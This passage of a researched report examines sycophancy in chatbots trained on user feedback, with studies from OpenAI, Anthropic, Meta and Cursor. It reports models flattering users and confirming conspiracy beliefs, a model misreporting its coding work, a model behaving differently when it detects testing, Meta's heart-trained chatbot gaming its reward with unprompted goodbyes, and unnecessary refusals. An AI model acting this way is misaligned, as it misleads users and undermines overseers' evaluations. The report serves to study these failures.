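In both accounts, good results with users outweighed staff concerns, but the accounts differ on how specific those concerns were. If testers had only a vague feeling that something was off, the main failure was the missing sycophancy test. If a specialist team had already named the problem, a test would have helped only if management had been willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI had first-hand knowledge but also a reason to play down any warnings. The Decoder's account could still be consistent with OpenAI's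 if the specialist team's objections reached management as complaints about tone.

The Decoder adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy problems. The rollback could not remove any sycophancy that predated the April update.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality, reliability and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence was hard to quantify. Staff would give more weight to hands-on testing, and volunteers would try some updates first in an "alpha" phase. The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

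These commitments address the April decision, since a tester's objection could now stop a release that users liked. But managers would still have to accept a judgement that conflicts with their metrics. TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI had moved the Model Behavior team under the head of post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. The team's founding leader, Joanne Jang, left the team to start another project within the company. The reorganisation could give the team more influence over training, or make it less independent of the people whose models it assesses.

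OpenAI also planned to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. It did not promise in either explanation to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that there was an easy fix. They thought targeted measures might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

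Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up, though it seems like a better target because people have time to find out whether advice was good. A company can easily count how often people return, but according to The Decoder, HH did well on that measure. People may return because ChatGPT gave them good advice or because it told them what they wanted to hear, and the count doesn't separate the two.

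OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. This would help people who find one style irritating, but users who choose the warmest personality may be the ones who most want agreement. It would need to vary the tone without changing how readily the model corrects a mistake.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped, and that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also brought back customisable personalities and a warmer tone that month.

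### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and meant to retire GPT-4o at the same time. Many users objected, some under the slogan #keep4o, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with four other older models. By then GPT-4o was central to several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour among users, and it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

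The campaign put pressure on OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, so the model stayed on sale for another six months despite scoring badly for sycophancy. Unlike the ratings, the campaign did not change the model's parameters.

The protest also casts some doubt on the idea that short-term feedback was the main problem. Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had used it for months, and would presumably have said they were satisfied in a long-term survey. They may have liked its sycophancy, but they may instead have valued its warmth or its writing, or simply disliked losing a familiar tool without warning. The protest doesn't show which of these motives mattered, and campaigners are unlikely to be typical of ChatGPT's users.

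In April, by contrast, users' complaints had helped to get the sycophantic model withdrawn. The Decoder describes a massive backlash against the flattery before the rollback. Yet users' ratings had helped to make the model more sycophantic. Users may have rated flattering answers highly and later complained because a rating concerns a single answer, and praise can seem deserved until the same person sees ChatGPT praise everything.

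### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI published sycophancy results with its next major model, GPT-5. The system card, a safety report released with the model, listed lower sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main (its direct successor) and 4 for gpt-5-thinking, a version that reasons before answering. Lower scores are better, so sycophancy on this test fell by 64% with gpt-5-main and 72% with gpt-5-thinking.

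A fixed set of prompts may not resemble what people ask in practice, so results from live use help. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists a preliminary test in which gpt-5-main reduced the prevalence of sycophancy by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These reductions are close to the offline ones, which suggests that the offline test measured something real. But they are relative, so they don't show how many sycophantic answers remained. Unlike the A/B tests in April, which recorded only what users liked and did, this test also measured sycophancy.

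Anthropic reported a similar improvement. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online fact-check of AI companies' claims, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic measured this with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds conversations with the model under test and another grades the transcripts. Because OpenAI and Anthropic used different conversations, graders and starting points, their percentages can't be used to tell whose models are less sycophantic. Independent benchmarks could allow that comparison. VentureBeat reported that the developer Tim Duffy released one, syco-bench, soon after the April incident.

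System cards from 2026 are less informative about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, lists no sycophancy evaluation among its sections. The closest equivalent is a test of emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations designed to provoke bad responses. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, against 98.9% for the model it replaced, which OpenAI did not consider a statistically significant difference. On a similar test about self-harm, the score fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users.

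These tests overlap with sycophancy but can't replace a measure of it. A model could comply with every policy on emotional reliance and still praise a bad business plan. The same limit applies to the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its alignment section also tests whether the model misleads users about its own work. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke such behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported what it had done at more than four times Astra's rate. This dishonesty is related to sycophancy, because a false report of success also tells users what they would like to hear, but it concerns the model's work rather than the user's beliefs.

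In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. A company that measured only sycophancy would have missed this change, or even counted some of it as progress.

Sonnet 5 was also much more likely than earlier models to say it was being tested, and its internal activity appeared to differ between evaluations and real use. Anthropic has so far found that this has only modest effects on the model's behaviour. If the effects grow, a model could be less sycophantic in a company's tests than with users, and measurements from live conversations, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-5, will become more important.

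## Why people rate agreeable advice highly

In OpenAI's A/B tests, users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, but the tests did not measure how its answers affected their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied both people's ratings and their judgement, using advice about personal conflicts, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

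Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even when it disagrees with what the user wrote. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it has both contradicted and flattered the user.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice. Each request came with a human answer, either a highly upvoted Reddit comment or a reply from a professional columnist. GPT-4o then labelled whether every answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

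The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the 49% is a difference in percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), includes the underlying counts. Among answers that took an explicit position, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 77% to 94% of the time, or 87% on average, a gap of about 48 points. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did.

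These percentages leave out about 70% of the answers, which took no explicit position. The researchers excluded them because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Across all answers, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25% and explicitly objected in 3%, compared with 12% and 19% for humans. Much of the difference therefore comes from how rarely the models objected. The human answers may also be blunter than a friend's, since they come from columnists and upvoted Reddit comments.

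The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault, so the human rate of siding with the writer is 0% by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, but a model that answered at random would score 50%. The result shows that models often disagree with Reddit readers about who is at fault. To show that models lean towards the writer, the test would also need posts where readers had taken the writer's side. Cheng and colleagues report that the finding holds with verdicts from online crowdworkers, which addresses the concern that Reddit's norms are unusual but not the lack of posts where the writer was judged to be in the right.

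The last dataset contains 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. In their explicit answers, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates describe older models. The results of their experiments on people should stay relevant for longer.

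### What the advice did to people

The three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. Readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the writers. One writer had told relatives about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised the writer. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the tone of the reply. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

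In the third experiment, participants talked to GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as justified in one condition and as unjustified in the other, and to stay polite in both.

The table shows how much sycophantic advice changed the average rating compared with critical advice, with 95% confidence intervals. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

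| Rating | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
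| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

The measure of willingness to make amends combines three questions: whether the participant should apologise, do something to improve the situation, or change something about themselves. Willingness was about 10% lower with sycophantic advice in the live chats, compared with 28% lower in the first experiment. The effect may have been smaller in the live chats because participants knew things about their own conflicts that they hadn't told the chatbot.

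These are stated intentions, which people don't always act on. The study's closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. However, the recipient was fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

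Each participant also encountered the advice only once, so the study can't show whether the effects last or build up. Myra Cheng, the lead author, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford Report, 2026), but testing that would take a much longer study.

### Why the ratings went up

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like to see themselves as decent, and that a sycophantic answer confirms that view without requiring them to change. They drew this explanation from earlier psychological research and did not test it directly.

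The data suggest that participants had trouble noticing the bias. In their written impressions, 7% of those who used the sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the critical one. Participants also rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic model's messages mentioned the other person's point of view. Participants who had not considered that point of view themselves would have had little reason to notice that it was missing.

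Participants who thought an AI had written the advice trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but the advice affected both groups' judgement about equally. A warmer tone made no significant difference to their judgement, so labelling AI advice or making it sound less friendly probably wouldn't do much to reduce its influence.

### What a reward model would learn

The live-chat results give a rough estimate of what such ratings would teach a reward model. The confidence interval implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the sycophantic model's lead of 0.46 is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sycophantic chat would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this probability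 to a reward gap of 0.37. If the base policy agrees with the user 20% of the time and β = 2, training on this gap would raise agreement to 34%.

Quality ratings don't measure the participants' reduced willingness to make amends, so a developer who collected only ratings would see the sycophantic model as an improvement. More ratings would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but they wouldn't reveal the harm.

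Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favour agreement more strongly than independent raters do. Participants who discussed their own conflicts in the live chats rated the sycophantic model higher in quality, but by a smaller margin than participants who imagined someone else's conflict. This is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts, although the experiments differed in too many other ways to test it fairly.

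### Liking praise or disliking blame

The critical model had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have preferred the sycophantic model largely because they disliked this verdict. Without a neutral condition, the experiments also can't separate how much the praise raised people's certainty from how much the criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but point out that people often read neutral answers as approval. Tactful advice that recognises what the user did well and still identifies the mistake might be a better alternative. Developers would presumably prefer such advice to either model's, but the experiments don't show how users would rate it.

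It is also unclear who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones and no outside group judged them. Some participants who became more certain they were right may have been right, and some who became more willing to apologise may not have been at fault. The first two experiments are better evidence of distorted judgement, because Reddit readers had already judged the writers to be in the wrong.

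Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports more reassuring results from 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of moral and non-moral decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from the choice they first leaned towards, although most experts in an accompanying survey had predicted otherwise. The model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice was informative enough to outweigh this. Increasing the sycophancy weakened the effect, which fits the findings of Cheng and colleagues. However, Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice.

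Schwardmann measured how far advice moved people from their starting point, while Cheng and colleagues compared people who received opposite advice. A model instructed to defend the user offers little that might change their mind, whereas an ordinary sycophantic model may still mention useful facts. The studies could also have found different preferences because they offered people different choices. People may strongly prefer praise to condemnation of their own conduct, but care much less about how flattering otherwise useful advice is. If so, the reward gap in real training data would depend heavily on which answers the developer chooses to compare.

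### How users rate real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million users' conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and in a validation sample more than 95% of its grades were within one severity level of a human's.

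Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation. In some conversations, it answered "CONFIRMED" to users who thought that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, users asked Claude to write messages to partners or family members and appeared to send them word for word.

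Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for beliefs, value judgements and actions alike. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect users rating personal advice more kindly than computer code. It is still a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

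Ratings were lower in some conversations that contained signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written that they "regretted it instantly". The method partly explains this drop, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and a user who expresses regret is unlikely to leave a thumbs-up. When users had adopted false beliefs, however, the share of thumbs-up stayed above average. Most of these users still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain.

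A reward model need not share users' preference for disempowering answers, but it may not correct the problem either. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, though the grader was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect.

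Anthropic employees led *Who's in Charge?*, and one of the company's own models did the grading. Anthropic concedes that analyses published by AI labs often address the lab's questions rather than those of outside researchers, and it has let three external institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data. The results of *Who's in Charge?* are unflattering to Anthropic, though, so bias in the company's favour is less of a concern.

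### Asking for ratings later

Both research teams recommend that developers consider long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. One way would be to ask users about advice some weeks after they received it. A user who sent an angry message and lost a friend could then report that the advice was bad, even if it had seemed excellent at the time.

Later approval would still be an imperfect guide to benefit. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being. Neither trial isolated sycophancy, but the results suggest that developers should measure well-being directly instead of inferring it from whether people come back. A delayed rating also reveals bad advice only if users find out that it was wrong. Someone who never apologised, on a chatbot's advice, may blame the end of a friendship on the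 other person's stubbornness and still rate the advice highly.

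## Meta's training on emoji reactions and engagement

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold an answer to react with a heart. Researchers at Meta trained a model on these hearts, much as OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs ratings, but the Meta researchers also published the weight they gave the new reward and its effect on the model's other scores. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want the same things as ordinary users, so a company should also learn from users' reactions.

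### Turning hearts into a reward

Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether users would keep using the chatbot. When the share of messages a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations. People who already enjoy a chatbot probably leave more hearts and also come back more often, so a model that attracts more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

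The researchers then collected a million examples, each containing an answer and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, and chose the examples so that 10% of the answers had a heart. They trained a small Llama model on these labels to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. In later conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

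The classifier's average scores also predicted well how users would react to a new model. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts and the change in the rate of heart reactions in live tests was 0.95. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions on the score. A model trained on the score can also raise it by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

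For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators. The heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
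|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted probability of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Acceptable requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live gains were smaller than the 18% and 33% increases in the classifier's predicted probability of a heart. The larger gain was 28% (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), which means 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The interval for the smaller gain was 0.7% to 19%. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is greater and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

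### What the extra hearts cost

Training on hearts mostly changed the model's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Among the most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between rewards are meaningful. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the drop of 0.07 at the lower weight corresponds to annotators preferring the original model's answer about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight to about 56%. The loss of helpfulness was therefore small at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one.

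Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both weights. Users rarely react warmly to refusals, so the heart classifier sometimes gave low scores to correct ones. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Users gave some hearts to answers they thought were correct, but someone who believes a false answer can like it just as much. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart score was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A company that uses it therefore needs another reward for accuracy.

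### Goodbyes that nobody asked for

People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to receive one, and the classifier learned to score farewells highly. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", even when the user wasn't leaving. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting, and when another typed gibberish, it responded with repeated farewells. Both models trained on hearts also ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question.

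This is a clear case of reward hacking, but it probably explains little of the 28% increase in hearts. At the higher weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if these extra farewells attracted hearts at twice the average rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, presumably the warmer tone. The farewells were the easiest change to notice and count, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that reading answers and measuring their sentiment could miss subtler effects.

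The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. They left this for future work and controlled the problem by giving hearts a lower weight. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated farewells, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the original model's answers.

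### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team worked on AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven built before the public launch in July 2024 and eight released after it. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. They measured its breadth (how regularly the average user was active during a test week) and its depth (the amount of activity among users who were active at all).

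These figures become available only after a release, so the team needed a substitute to train on. It mainly used reward models trained on annotators' comparisons of how engaging answers were. This gave the team more control over data quality than user signals did.

In week-long live tests, seven of the eight released versions increased both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Letting characters generate images on request added 1.7% to breadth, so some of the improvement did not come from better conversation. But the text also improved in some ways. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and unnecessary refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%.

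Version 12 was the exception, with breadth up only 0.05% and depth down 2.9%. Yet 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, the reward model had scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's. On internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors, this win rate was only 43.7%. Emoji use had also risen sharply around versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored too highly.

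The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and tries to keep the win rate measured by its reward models below 65%, ideally around 60%. The reward models were unreliable. On interactive chats collected after their training, they matched annotators' choices only 50–55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A new version that wins very often when scored by them has probably learned some of their quirks. Engagement recovered in the next three versions, which stayed under the limit. But the exact limit is based largely on one failure, and another company's reward model might need a different one.

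### Why user signals made a poor direct reward

Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They judged these classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, partly because version 12 had failed and partly because they found biases in the signals.

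Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The classifier therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when a question would have led to a better result. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The same pattern produced the farewells in Meta AI.

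The share of positive reactions varied greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions well from the task alone, regardless of the answer. It could also rely on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Such shortcuts do less damage when training compares several answers to the same prompt. The task and the mood of the earlier conversation are the same for every answer, so their effect on the rewards cancels out. But a classifier that depends on these clues has learned little about which answer is better. The clues also distort comparisons between prompts. For instance, Meta's main reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations. When the team selected the lowest-scoring prompts for extra training, it got about four times too many romantic and role-play chats.

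In the end, the team used the classifiers for thumbs-up and continued conversation only in rejection sampling, a form of best-of-N that adds the winning answer to the fine-tuning data if its score is high enough. This limits how far any one selection can shift the model, but repeated selection can still shift it too far. Han and colleagues chose among only four answers at a time, yet after roughly 10,000 training steps their model still produced the unwanted farewells.

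Removing a bias from the reward doesn't always keep it out of the model's answers either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis before the reward model scored the answers, so emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

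### Engagement as a goal

A company could fix all these biases and still be training its model toward the wrong goal. Heavy use doesn't show that people got good answers, just as return visits to ChatGPT don't. People may even keep typing because the answers are bad. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They found that after the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were further attempts to get a better answer. People chat with characters for different reasons, but the number of messages doesn't show how good those conversations were either.

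Deep engagement can also be a sign of dependence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found Claude conversations in which users asked for ready-made romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. These users came straight back for the next message, and their conversations would count as successes by Meta's measures.

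Two signals of user satisfaction can push a model in opposite directions. Training on heart reactions led Meta AI to end conversations, while rewarding longer conversations would lead a model to prolong them, and neither signal depends on whether users got what they came for.

There is a reasonable case for measuring engagement in an entertainment product, since people are free to leave and a character that nobody wants to talk to has failed. Nie and colleagues also ran safety checks and tracked problems such as preachy answers. But the main response measures they report include neither sycophancy nor users' well-being, and a week is too short to show whether confiding in a character every day makes someone better off. The risk is greatest for the most susceptible users, whom models in simulations have learned to manipulate to win their approval.

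### Users who never react

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If these users differ from everyone else, a model that learns from them will serve the rest less well. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or a different mix of users had started leaving ratings.

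Reactions also depend on the kind of answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate whether a user likes an answer from whether the user acts on it, for example by copying it. For hearts, this gives

P(heart) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts to an answer of this kind)

Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer, and 1 in 1,000 of those users leaves a heart on it. Suppose also that 60% like a warm goodbye, and 1 in 100 of those users leaves a heart. The factual answer then gets a heart 0.08% of the time and the goodbye 0.6%. A classifier that treats every missing heart as a dislike will score the goodbye more than seven times as high, although fewer people like it.

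Wang and colleagues correct for this by training one estimator for liking, p, and another for reacting, t. If an answer has no reaction, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

With p = 0.8 and t = 0.1, the training counts the silent user as 78% satisfied instead of as a definite dislike.

The researchers tested their method on three datasets of explicit ratings, hiding some of the positive ones to imitate users who don't react. A reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true preferences. With the correction, it explained 31%, 52% and 79%. But 10% of satisfied users reacted in the hardest test, whereas Meta's users left a heart on only about 0.2% of the messages they liked, assuming they liked half of those they received.

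Reactions alone can't show how many users like an answer. A reaction rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 10% of those react, or that 10% like it and 80% of those react. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but only if its estimates of these probabilities are correct. A company could check the estimates by asking a random sample of users for ratings. Even a perfect correction would only recover what users like, so if most users like flattery, the corrected reward model will favour it too.

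Chang and colleagues tried collecting feedback without requiring users to click on anything. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowdworkers reading answers from language models, and used webcams to track where they looked. Reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, probably because people have to scroll to read them. The workers had agreed to be recorded, but ordinary chatbot users may object to having their eyes tracked.

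### Learning from what users write next

Users express themselves more often in words than in emojis. Jin and colleagues, several of them Meta researchers, found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat asked for another attempt and gave some feedback on the last one. Only 1.25% were praise. Follow-up messages are therefore a better source of criticism than hearts, which record only approval.

In one of their methods, a model rewrites its earlier answer to take account of the user's reply, and direct preference optimisation then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. As judged by another model, this raised the trained model's win rate against the original ChatGPT answers by 23.4 percentage points. Without a step that removed low-quality examples, the gain was only 2.5 points. A reward model did most of that filtering, so any bias in its ratings could still get into the training data.

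Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message without a reward model. Suppose that a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The researchers show the complaint to the same model and measure how it changes the probability of each word in the original answer. The training signal for a word is

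ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the complaint makes a word half as likely, the signal is about −0.69, and training makes that word less likely in future. If the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for their feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and slightly improved its results on every other benchmark. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, the model improved less and did slightly worse on hard maths and coding prompts.

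Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, because the method doesn't distinguish good feedback from bad. The method could also make a model more sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, backed down too easily. If a model like that learned from its own reaction to "Are you sure?", it would become less likely to give the right answer in the first place. None of the main benchmarks measured sycophancy, so the size of this risk is unknown.

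In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success with follow-up messages. They asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. Models trained on rewrites from WildChat did better on a benchmark of short questions than models trained on new answers written without seeing the complaint, but worse on a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests. This may be because complaints often add wishes that were not in the original request, and a model trained to guess such wishes may pay less attention to clear instructions. Praise was also an unreliable guide, since some users praised models for complying with harmful requests.

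### Cursor's training on programmers' behaviour

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, also trains on what its users do, but coding produces signals that better reflect whether the model's work was useful. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion shown, which avoids much of the problem of users who give no feedback.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

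0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion raises the model's expected reward only when p is above 25%. A reward for acceptances with no penalty for rejections would train it to interrupt constantly. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

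Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, learns from a wider range of user responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without confidence intervals.

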